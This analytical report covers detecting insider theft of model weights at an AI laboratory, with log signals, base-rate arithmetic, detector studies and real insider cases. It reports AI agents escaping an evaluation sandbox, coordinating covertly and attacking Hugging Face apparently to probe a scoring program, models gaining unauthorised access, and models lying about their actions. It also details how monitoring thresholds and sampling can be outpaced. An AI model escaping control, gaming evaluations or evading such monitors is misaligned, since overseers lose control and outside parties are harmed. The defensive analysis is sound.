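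Quantising a model means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the 2-terabyte checkpoint to about 500 gigabytes. The records would show a full read of the checkpoint, a large new file whose hash matches no known checkpoint, and often a transfer to a test server. Of the four tasks, quantising looks most like theft because it produces a working copy of the model that is easier to move.

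Extracting activations also starts with a full read, but the output size depends on how much text the researcher runs through the model. One layer's activations took up 64 megabytes in the debugging example. For 10 million tokens, they would take up 320 gigabytes and still contain no weights.

| Task | Read from storage | New files | Where the files normally go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a diverging run | 10 TB | A few plots | The notebook |
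| Comparing two checkpoints | 4 TB | A short table | The notebook |
| Quantising | 2 TB | 500 GB | A test server inside the protected environment |
| Extracting activations | 2 TB | 64 MB to 320 GB | An analysis server |
| Stealing a checkpoint | 2 TB | Up to 2 TB | A machine outside the laboratory's control |

The theft reads no more than any of the innocent tasks.

### Facts that help to separate them

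The destination of copied weights is probably the most useful fact, since none of the four tasks requires sending weights out of the protected environment. Innocent exceptions, such as a move to a new data centre, are rare, and the security team can approve them in advance. Checking transfers against a list of approved destinations would also catch researchers who carelessly copy a checkpoint to a spare server.

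The volume of data a researcher reads is hard to interpret without knowing what the task needs. Reading 10 terabytes is reasonable when debugging a diverging run but odd when studying one layer of one checkpoint. Researchers could estimate the volume in their access requests. They often won't know how much they will have to read, as in the debugging example, but they should find it easier to predict how much they will need to export.

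A reviewer can compare the session with the approved project. If a researcher asked to plot training curves, quantising the newest checkpoint needs explaining, though it would be expected if the request was to test a smaller version of that checkpoint. Often the explanation will be harmless. Kelly (2025), a retired FBI agent, says in the fireside chat *Control & Computer Security* that most minor security violations come from people trying to get their job done. His interviewer, Buck Shlegeris, replies that this makes malicious activity harder to spot. Quick approvals should therefore reduce the number of innocent mismatches.

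Timing can also matter, particularly when someone copies files shortly before resigning. But people who are leaving have good reasons to open old work, such as handing it over to a colleague.

Finally, the notebook, storage and network logs should agree. For an innocent quantisation, the notebook log would contain the cell that started the conversion, the storage log a matching read and write, and the network log an internal transfer of about 500 gigabytes. A full read of the checkpoint with no matching cell or job is worth asking about, though the cause may well be a failed recorder or an overnight job that lost its ID. Noticing the mismatch requires someone who can see all three logs. Kelly describes the US government's insider-threat teams as small groups with access to all the data feeds.

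### Why code rarely settles intent

Suppose the code log contains these lines:

```
for name, tensor in checkpoint.items():
    save(tensor, output_folder / name)
```

Suppose a notebook cell writes each tensor to its own file in `output_folder`. A researcher might run it to prepare a checkpoint for a quantising tool, and a thief might run the same code to copy the weights. The difference is the location of `output_folder`, which may be set in another cell or a settings file. Even the folder's full path may not show which machine holds it, so the investigator has to check the storage and network logs.

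The code is more useful once investigators have the researcher's explanation to compare it with. If she says she looked only at layer 40 but her code loops over every tensor, they know to ask about the loop, though she may simply have forgotten it.

AI agents can leave more evidence of purpose because someone usually gives them written instructions. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Uber that records the user's request, the agent's reasoning and each tool it calls. They built it because ordinary security software can show that an agent wrote a file but not why. If a user asks for a summary of a support ticket but the agent reads login keys and contacts an outside website, a reviewer can see that the actions don't fit the request. The agent's own account of its reasons is weaker evidence because AI models have lied about their actions in experiments that Pistillo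 and colleagues cite.

### How long a copy takes

Sending two terabytes takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 56 hours at 10 megabytes per second.

| What leaves | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint (2 TB) | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 56 hours |
| Checkpoint quantised to 4 bits (500 GB) | 7 minutes | 67 minutes | 14 hours |
| One file of activations (64 MB) | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 6 seconds |
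| Steering vector (130 KB) | Under 0.02 seconds | Under 0.02 seconds | Under 0.02 seconds |

Suppose the laboratory sets an alert for when one person's total outgoing data reaches 100 gigabytes, about as much as an ordinary researcher sends in three years. At 1 gigabit per second, the alert would come after 13 minutes, when 5 per cent of the checkpoint had been copied out. If staff took another 30 minutes to stop the transfer, a further 225 gigabytes would get out. At 10 gigabits per second, the whole checkpoint would be out before they stopped it. The alert should therefore pause the transfer automatically and let staff decide whether to resume it.

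The volume of outgoing data is a strong sign of whole-checkpoint theft because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send out that much. It is nearly useless for detecting the theft of small model artifacts. The steering vector is about 500 times smaller than the file of activations that an ordinary session produces. The laboratory would have to rely on less direct signs that the vector was stolen, such as a high score from software that rates how unusual a session is.

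### One theft in 100,000 sessions

Suppose that one of the laboratory's 100,000 sessions each year is a theft. Its detection software flags 90 per cent of thefts and 1 per cent of innocent sessions, which sounds good. The laboratory wants to know the software's precision, the share of alerts that point to real misconduct. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(theft | alert) = P(alert | theft) × P(theft) / [P(alert | theft) × P(theft) + P(alert | innocent) × P(innocent)]

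With the laboratory's numbers, this is

0.9 × 0.00001 / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0009

The precision is about 0.09 per cent. In an average year, the software raises about 1,000 false alerts and 0.9 true ones.

An alert still raises the chance of theft from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100. That may justify a quick look at the network log, but it is far too low to justify an accusation. Catching more thefts would hardly help, because even if the software caught every one, only 0.1 per cent of alerts would be genuine. For half the alerts to be genuine, the software could flag only about 1 innocent session in 110,000.

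The rate of one theft a year is invented, and nobody has published a real rate for AI laboratories. If the laboratory had one theft every ten years, the precision would be about ten times lower still.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to computer break-ins, using a hypothetical small installation that produces a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches 70 per cent of the intrusive records instead, the share falls only to 58 per cent. But if it wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms are real,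 even if it catches every intrusive record.

Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and he expected security officers to learn to ignore the alarms. His rates were assumptions too, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

A rule that few innocent sessions can trigger avoids much of the problem. Suppose the laboratory makes five legitimate outgoing transfers of more than 100 gigabytes a year, and the volume alert catches 90 per cent of checkpoint thefts. In a year with one attempted theft, it would produce 5 false alerts and an average of 0.9 true ones, a precision of about 15 per cent. For whole checkpoints, this rule is far better than the software that scores how unusual sessions are.

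### Adding a second signal

The laboratory can also wait for two signals before treating a session as suspicious. Suppose a second detector, which checks sessions against approved projects, also flags 90 per cent of thefts and 1 per cent of innocent sessions. If the detectors err independently, both flag 81 per cent of thefts (0.9 × 0.9) and 0.01 per cent of innocent sessions (0.01 × 0.01). The laboratory would have about 10 false alerts a year and 0.81 true ones, a precision of about 7.5 per cent. It would miss slightly more thefts than with one detector but have 990 fewer false alerts.

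Real signals are often not independent. An urgent fault in a training run could make a researcher read an unusual amount of data and also work outside her approved project. If 20 per cent of the innocent sessions flagged by the first detector also set off the second, there would be 200 false alerts and the precision would be 0.4 per cent. The laboratory should therefore prefer signals with different innocent causes. For example, it should pair a large read with an unapproved destination rather than with a long-running cell, which is nearly the same signal as a large read.

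Resignation dates instead identify a group of sessions with a higher base rate of theft. Suppose 20 researchers leave each year, and half of all thefts happen in a leaver's last 20 working days. Those days contain 800 sessions, so about 1 in 1,600 would be a theft. Running the original software only on those sessions would produce 8 false alerts and 0.45 true ones a year, a precision of about 5 per cent. The laboratory would still need another way to catch the other half of thefts, and nearly all the leavers it checked would be innocent.

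Research on simulated data suggests that combining log sources can cut false alerts considerably. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports that requiring supporting evidence across log sources cut false alerts from 79.72 to 6.32 a day in a simulated company of 1,000 employees. (The paper mistakenly calls the data real.) A low number of false alerts doesn't by itself show that a method works, since another method in the same comparison raised only 0.42 a day but found almost none of the insiders.

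Requiring two signals can also miss a whole type of insider. In *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), a simulated employee carelessly puts a password in shared code and does nothing else suspicious. A two-signal rule would never catch him, so Flynt runs a separate scan for passwords. The example laboratory could similarly raise an alert for an unapproved checkpoint transfer alone.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma: responding to every signal is expensive when so few users are attackers, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. After a single weak signal, a laboratory could keep the alert open and contact nobody until a second arrives. Because a checkpoint can be copied out in 27 minutes, waiting would be safe only if the laboratory also held that person's large outgoing transfers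 in the meantime.

### Scoring cells instead of sessions

Detection software can score each cell as it runs instead of waiting for the session to end. This could give an earlier warning, but with many more chances to be wrong. The laboratory runs about 270 cells per session, or 27 million a year. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 270,000 false alerts a year, more than 1,000 per working day.

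Suppose the theft involves ten cells and the software flags nine. Then 9 of about 270,000 flagged cells, or 0.003 per cent, are part of the theft. If errors in different cells are independent, the chance that an innocent session gets at least one alert is 1 − 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 93 per cent. To flag only 1 per cent of innocent sessions, the software could wrongly flag no more than about 1 cell in 27,000.

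In practice, false alarms would cluster, because a researcher who does something unusual in one cell will often do it again in the next. The laboratory can group alerts by session to reduce their number. It should still ask any supplier who advertises a 1 per cent false-alarm rate whether that means 1 per cent of cells, sessions or people.

### The CERT datasets

Companies rarely publish logs of their employees' activity, so most research uses simulated data. The best-known are the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University, which simulate office workers logging in, opening files, sending e-mail, browsing the web and plugging in storage devices. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 contains about 32.8 million activities by 1,000 employees, including 7,316 malicious ones by 70 insiders. Version r5.2 has 2,000 employees and 99 insiders.

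These datasets have far more misconduct than the example laboratory. Seven per cent of the employees in r4.2 are insiders, which is why *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) calls that version "dense". Some tests use much higher proportions of malicious data. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), 1 per cent of the simulated log messages are malicious. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026), 46 per cent of the test data from r5.2 is malicious.

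The table shows how much this matters. It applies the same hypothetical detector to each setting, assuming a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Setting | Share that is malicious | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Test data of Alghamdi and colleagues | 46% | 99% |
| Simulated messages in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach* | 1% | 48% |
| Single activities in CERT r4.2 | 0.022% | 2% |
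| Sessions at the example laboratory | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| Cells at the example laboratory | 0.00004% | 0.003% |

CERT's innocent employees are also too easy to tell from its insiders. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise CERT's repetitive behaviour and its lack of network traffic and system logs. They had AI agents play the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month, including some who carried out attacks. Existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT but only 0.83 on the new data. (F1 combines precision with the share of malicious cases found, and 1 is perfect.) The detectors also did much worse when the data differed from their training data, which is a serious weakness for a laboratory whose tools and models keep changing.

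Even in the new data, attacks account for about a fifth of the log entries, which is far from realistic. Little in either simulation resembles a research laboratory, where hundreds of people routinely open the files a thief would want.

### Language-model detectors

Several recent detectors use language models to read the logs. Alghamdi and colleagues had one model score each group of ten events on 17 risk indicators, such as the use of USB drives, and a second model classify the scores. Their best version for insider threats found 94 per cent of the malicious groups, and 49 per cent of the groups it flagged were malicious, giving an F1 score of 0.64. A single model that did everything in one step had an F1 score of only 0.31.

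The 0.64 is only slightly better than the 0.63 that a program would have scored by flagging everything, since nearly half the test data was malicious. The figures imply that the detector also flagged about 86 per cent of the innocent groups. Those groups came from just before and after the insiders' attacks, though, so they may have been unusually hard to classify. Alghamdi and colleagues make no claim about the false-alarm rate in real use.

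Flynt compared ten language models on a simulated company with three insiders. All ten identified both insiders in the main test, but before any misconduct had begun, the best models flagged 1 of 48 innocent employees and the worst flagged 39. Eight also accused an employee whose account an insider had taken over. The other two noticed that the suspicious login came from an unfamiliar device while the employee was working normally on his own device. A laboratory would need this kind of reasoning to avoid blaming the owner of a stolen account, though a test with so few insiders can't show how reliably any model does it.

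A detector's score may also depend on a person's job or personality. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on CERT records that included each employee's place in the organisation and a simulated personality profile. When the detector's score covered the whole record, it ranked an insider's day of misconduct above one of the same person's normal days 68 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent). When the score covered only behaviour, this rose to 85 per cent. A laboratory should therefore compare researchers with their own past sessions and check that the score doesn't mostly reflect an unusual job.

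Angdembay also examined explanations that attribute an alert to particular patterns inside the model. In 33 of 34 runs, a small, deliberately chosen change to how an explanation was tested removed most of the patterns' apparent effect or reversed it. Reviewers should be wary of treating such an explanation as additional evidence against someone.

The best evidence from a real workplace comes from Uber, where the system described by Li and colleagues reads more than 10,000 AI-agent sessions a day. Of the alerts it sent to human analysts, 34 per cent were real problems, 17 per cent were real but harmless (mostly the company's own security tests) and 49 per cent were false. The false alerts came largely from complicated sessions, such as when an agent analysed a large body of code. Checkpoint debugging might cause similar false alerts.

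Uber's precision is hundreds of times higher than the example laboratory's 0.09 per cent, mainly because its analysts were usually finding a common problem. Most of the real problems were passwords and other credentials that people had exposed by accident, while most other kinds of attack were extremely rare. Credentials also have recognisable patterns, so a simple filter that looked for them was right in 206 of 212 cases without using a language model.

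In a separate benchmark, the same system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 innocent tasks. But a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent tasks would still have about a 7 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 260. The example laboratory would need about 300,000 innocent sessions without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that its false-alarm rate was below 1 in 100,000, and collecting that many would take three years.

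## What records showed in real insider cases

Four recent cases at Google, xAI and OpenAI give some idea of how companies catch real insiders, which simulated employees can't show. Three cases involved engineers, and one involved a large group of AI agents. The question in each is whether a record revealed the misconduct or only explained it after someone had noticed it another way. Only the Google case has ended in a criminal conviction, and much of what follows about the others is allegation.

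### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to his indictment, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* puts the total at more than 500 files. Prosecutors said that over the same period he secretly began working for two AI start-ups in China, one of which he had founded.

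Five hundred files in a year is about ten a week, which would be hard to notice among an engineer's ordinary work. An alert set at 100 gigabytes of outgoing data, like the example laboratory's, would probably never have gone off.

Google first questioned Ding in December 2023, after learning that he had uploaded some files. He told an internal investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no intention of leaving. Soon afterwards he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched his own company at an investor conference in China. According to the indictment, it searched the history of his network activity only after learning this, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the oldest of which were about 19 months old.

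The December warning therefore concerned only the last of the copying. When its investigator spoke to Ding, Google had already confirmed that he had made an upload, and searching his older transfers that day would probably have revealed the rest about three weeks sooner. Such a search takes little work compared with monitoring everyone, and a confirmed upload makes it much more likely that there were earlier ones.

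The case also shows that door records, which NIST suggests comparing with computer logs, can't establish who was carrying a badge. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the building three times to make it look as if he was there. Investigators need camera footage or a witness to identify the person who used the badge.

Google could find the old uploads only because it had kept the records. At the example laboratory, an investigator looking back 19 months would still have the record of transfers, but not the code or the screen video.

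The FBI obtained warrants to search Ding's home and his cloud account. The account mattered because a stored copy of a file shows what the suspect took, while an upload log may show only the file's name and size. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Li in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that Li, then an engineer there, copied confidential files from his work laptop in late July, a few days before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered this on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent such copying. It also says that Li later admitted taking files.

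If xAI's account is right, this is the clearest case among the four examples of a company catching someone by reading its own logs. But the software had not prevented the copying, and the review came about two and a half weeks afterward. If xAI had checked leavers' recent activity, as the example laboratory might, it would have looked at Li's records on the day he resigned, about two weeks before the review.

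In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company that sued while the case continues, but does not settle whether its allegations are true.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Staff found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the *Financial Times*.

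On 9 October, the FBI arrested Alfozan, who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

The conference room had no camera when the recorder was installed. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes an FBI affidavit that says other cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. (Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli report on the same case, gives eight occasions.) On 28 September, the day someone compiled the recorder's software, he was there from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. An engineer can have many reasons to be near a meeting room in his own office, so this footage would have meant little before the recorder was discovered.

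The strongest footage came from a camera that was in place by 5 October, after staff had found the recorder. It showed Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff searched a bag he had left in another room and found a second, similar recorder with his wallet and identity card. The security team obtained both pieces of evidence because it already knew what to look for.

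#### Questions to an internal AI tool

The complaint also cites questions Alfozan asked an AI productivity tool inside OpenAI. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* lists questions about buildings, the capacity and calendars of meeting rooms, and where executives and outside partners met. Kikar HaShabbat dates the questions from 17 August to 16 September, so the first came 44 days before staff found the recorder. Antena 3 reports that, in later filings, prosecutors said he had also repeatedly asked OpenAI's Codex about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi state-backed AI company.

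It isn't known whether any of these questions raised an alert at the time. Gioino asked OpenAI whether it had known about the questions before the discovery but had not received an answer by publication.

Most of the questions would look innocent individually. If each of the example laboratory's 200 researchers asked an internal tool about a meeting room once a week, there would be about 10,000 questions a year, and an alert on every one would be useless. A narrower rule could flag people who repeatedly ask about rooms they have no permission to use. The list would still include employees who were lost, curious or arranging a meeting for their manager, but it might be short enough to check.

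The most incriminating prompts in the complaint came from a different chatbot account, one linked to Alfozan's wife. Between 24 and 30 September, someone used it to ask about building, installing and concealing an audio recorder. According to Gioino, investigators connected the account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses, and the complaint does not charge his wife. Either spouse could have used a shared home connection, so the address alone can't show who typed the prompts. An employer's logs would not normally include a relative's personal account, so a laboratory could not count on having such evidence before the police became involved.

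OpenAI says its security team used AI to identify the person responsible, but the company did not respond to requests for more information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders can't judge how much the AI contributed without knowing which records it searched and how many innocent people it also flagged.

#### What investigators found later

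At first, investigators couldn't show that the recorder had captured anything. OpenAI copied its memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt the files. According to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations made throughout September. They also reported finding a photograph of a confidential business document on his phone. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours.

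OpenAI believed that the device its staff found was installed on 28 September. If the prosecutors are right, the recording began weeks earlier, although World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴* reports that the indictment covers only 28 September to 5 October. A security team that finds one incident should therefore be slow to assume it was the first.

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out that prosecutors have charged Alfozan with interception, not espionage or theft of trade secrets. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed either of those crimes or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, according to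 The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, and his trial is due to start on 20 January. His lawyers deny that he was working for Saudi intelligence and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that when the FBI arrested Alfozan, he and his family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after the arrest. His lawyers said his wife had to leave because of immigration rules and that he was about to start parental leave. Whatever the reason for the trip, a security team that took two weeks to review its records would have finished after he had left the country.

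### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

California is suing OpenAI over the incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The allegation about earlier signs reflects worse on OpenAI's monitoring, because it implies that evidence was available and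 nobody acted on it. OpenAI may dispute this in court.

METR examined the detailed records the agents left in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

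METR used the agents' messages to describe how the agents worked together as well as what they broke into. Human conspirators seldom leave such a full written record, although the two intruders who typed messages to each other at NERSC came close. A laboratory that recorded only the channels it had set up for its agents might have had no copy of the agents' message board.

METR was more cautious about motive. It said the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents' messages are good evidence of what they told each other, but weaker evidence of why they acted. Investigators can be surer of how many agents took part than of their motives.

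The records came too late to help detect the attack while it was happening. It lasted roughly two and a half days, so even a slow alert could have interrupted it. OpenAI has since described monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

### Detection compared with later proof

| Case | First warning | Delay after the first known act | What records added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (convicted) | Uploads that Google noticed in December 2023 | About 19 months | More than 500 earlier uploads |
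| Li (civil allegations) | xAI's routine review of security logs | About two and a half weeks | Little that is public |
| Alfozan (charged, pleaded not guilty) | Recorder found in a routine check | Up to a month | Sightings near the room and questions to AI tools |
| OpenAI's agents | Report from Hugging Face | Several days | Number of agents and how they coordinated |

xAI says the first warning about Li came from a log. Google noticed some of Ding's uploads, but only after missing most of them for more than a year. Of the other two cases, one came to light through a search of a room and the other through the victim. The records were much more useful once investigators had a person or group of agents to look at.

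The example laboratory's numbers help to explain why. When its detection software searches every session for one theft a year, only about 0.09 per cent of the alerts are real. If a tip identified the right researcher, who held 500 sessions that year, searching only those would produce about 5 false alerts and an average of 0.9 true ones, so about 15 per cent of the alerts would be real. The same software does better because the tip excludes 99.5 per cent of the innocent sessions.

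The four cases support keeping transfer records for years and searching a suspect's whole history. None is known to involve a recorded notebook session on a protected checkpoint, so the cases can't show how well a log of notebook cells would work as evidence. Ding took documents, Alfozan is accused of recording conversations, and the agents attacked another company.

The four known cases also can't show how often companies miss a theft, because an undetected theft never reaches a court or an official report. The true number of incidents could be four or forty. Ding drew attention by pitching a company to investors, and Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked. Someone who copied a checkpoint and ran it privately might never give anyone a reason to search the logs.

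## Reviewing recorded sessions

A security team without a tip has to choose which recordings to review. It can watch everything, take a random sample, follow up alerts, check people who leave or change access, or have an AI system read every session first. The most labor-intensive method takes more than 200 times as many staff hours as the least, and the methods find different kinds of misconduct.

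### Five ways to review

The example laboratory records 300,000 hours of sessions a year. Watching them all at four times normal speed would take 75,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 1,800 hours a year, so the laboratory would need about 42 reviewers for its 200 researchers. Reading the code logs instead would take just as long. A three-hour session has about 270 cells, and at ten seconds a cell a reviewer would need 45 minutes, the same as for watching the video at four times speed.

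A team that watches everything might notice misconduct that nobody anticipated. But 42 more people would see unreleased results and training settings. If each had a 2 per cent chance of leaking something, the figure Nevo used to illustrate the risk to weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 57 per cent.

| Method | Reviewers' hours a year | Delay | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch everything at four times speed | 75,000 | Days | Anything visible on the screen |
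| Watch a random 1 per cent | 750 | About a week, with a weekly draw | Mostly repeated misconduct |
| Check 1,000 alerts | 333 | Minutes to days | Whatever the detection software covers |
| Watch leavers' last 20 working days | 600 | Up to a month | Theft shortly before someone leaves |
| AI reads everything and people check 1 per cent | 333 | Minutes to days | Misconduct that shows in text and logs |

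Reviewing the 1,000 false alerts from the earlier calculation, at 20 minutes each, would take less than a fifth of one reviewer's year. A prompt response needs more staff, because having one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time reviewers. They would spend only 4 per cent of their time on alerts.

Spending 600 hours reviewing departing researchers' sessions is reasonable if half of all thefts happen in researchers' last weeks, as the earlier example assumed. A similar review makes sense when researchers move to another team or gain access to a newer checkpoint. Reviewers can also find that someone still has permissions they no longer need.

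Having an AI system read the sessions first is inexpensive. The laboratory's 27 gigabytes of cell text a year come to about 7 billion tokens. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, reading it all once would cost about $14,000. Printed output and repeated readings would add to the cost, but the total could still be less than one reviewer's salary.

### What a random sample catches

If a thief needs only one session, a 1 per cent random sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. If misconduct occurs in *k* sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, where *s* is the share of sessions sampled.

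| Share reviewed | 1 bad session | 10 bad sessions | 50 bad sessions | 100 bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

Someone who copied a few files a week for a year, as Ding did, would therefore run a considerable risk of being caught even with a 1 per cent sample. These figures assume that the reviewer always recognises misconduct. If the reviewer recognises it half the time, a 1 per cent sample is only as effective as a 0.5 per cent sample reviewed perfectly.

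When reviewers sample only a small share of activity, they are unlikely to see any particular incident. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison, reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2 per cent sample of some of its AI agents' traffic. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

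Reviewers may also find nothing in a sample. Anthropic checked a representative sample of its post-training data, which it uses to shape a model's behaviour, against its published principles for Claude models. It found nothing that other reviews weren't already catching, so it no longer runs the check routinely. A clean sample would not by itself be a good reason for the example laboratory to stop its reviews. If its reviewers found nothing in 1,000 sessions over a year, that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with up to about 3 bad sessions per 1,000, or 300 a year.

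Random sampling is much better at measuring common carelessness. If 2 per cent of sessions printed a password, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would include about 20 that did. Random sampling also covers sessions that the detection software does not flag, so it can reveal a kind of problem the software isn't designed to detect.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention when most alerts are false. Security staff complained of it well before AI agents added to their work. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres and interviewed 21. Many of the alarms the practitioners described were technically correct but had been triggered by legitimate activity. An alert about a researcher quantising a checkpoint for an approved test would be of this kind. The study was qualitative, so the 99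 per cent in its title is not a measured rate.

*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received software reminders about patients. For each additional reminder during a visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance, but the study found no sign that clinicians paid less attention to a newly introduced alert over time. This suggests that the laboratory should first remove duplicates, for example by grouping a session's alerts into one case.

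People are more likely to miss things that are rare, even when they are not tired. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. At the example laboratory, about 1 alert in 1,100 would be real. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the real alerts, the laboratory would catch 63 per cent of thefts instead of 90. Reading a log differs from glancing at an image, so reviewers could miss a larger or smaller share.

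False alarms also prevent OpenAI from alerting staff around the clock about everything it monitors, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can wake someone at night. Most others reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off such notifications for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Under a working-hours rule, an alert at 6 p.m. on Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

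### Hospital audits of patient records

The closest parallel to a checkpoint log may be a hospital's log of who opened each patient's record. Hundreds of employees need to open these sensitive records, nearly always for good reasons, but the log doesn't include the reasons.

In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) tried to supply the missing reasons. They observed that a hospital's database often contains the explanation for an access. For example, a patient's appointment with a doctor explains why the doctor opened the record. Their software searched for such connections automatically, including those through groups of staff who often work together. In data from the University of Michigan Health System, it could explain more than 94 per cent of the accesses in the log.

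An AI laboratory could match checkpoint reads to approved projects, scheduled jobs and open fault reports. If this explained 94 per cent of the example laboratory's sessions, 6,000 a year would remain. Checking those at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one reviewer works in a year. Research is less predictable than a clinic's appointments, so the unexplained share could well be larger.

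An explanation for an access also doesn't prove innocence. A doctor who has an appointment with a patient can still look up something in the record for gossip, and a researcher with an approved quantisation project has a good reason to make a small copy of the model and an opportunity to steal it. Matching accesses to explanations works best for catching curiosity and carelessness, where the person had no work reason to open the file. Hospitals also get tips that laboratories won't, because a patient may notice that a neighbour knows about their diagnosis.

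### Who can judge a session

A security analyst knows what an unusual login or transfer looks like but may not understand the research. Suppose a cell contains this line:

```
direction = cautious.mean(0) - reckless.mean(0)
```

An analyst may see a program subtract one average from another and save a small file without realising why the file matters. An interpretability researcher would recognise it as a steering vector, made by comparing the model's activations when it writes cautious answers with those when it writes reckless ones. The analyst might also be needlessly alarmed by a loop over every tensor in a checkpoint that only computes one number for each tensor's size.

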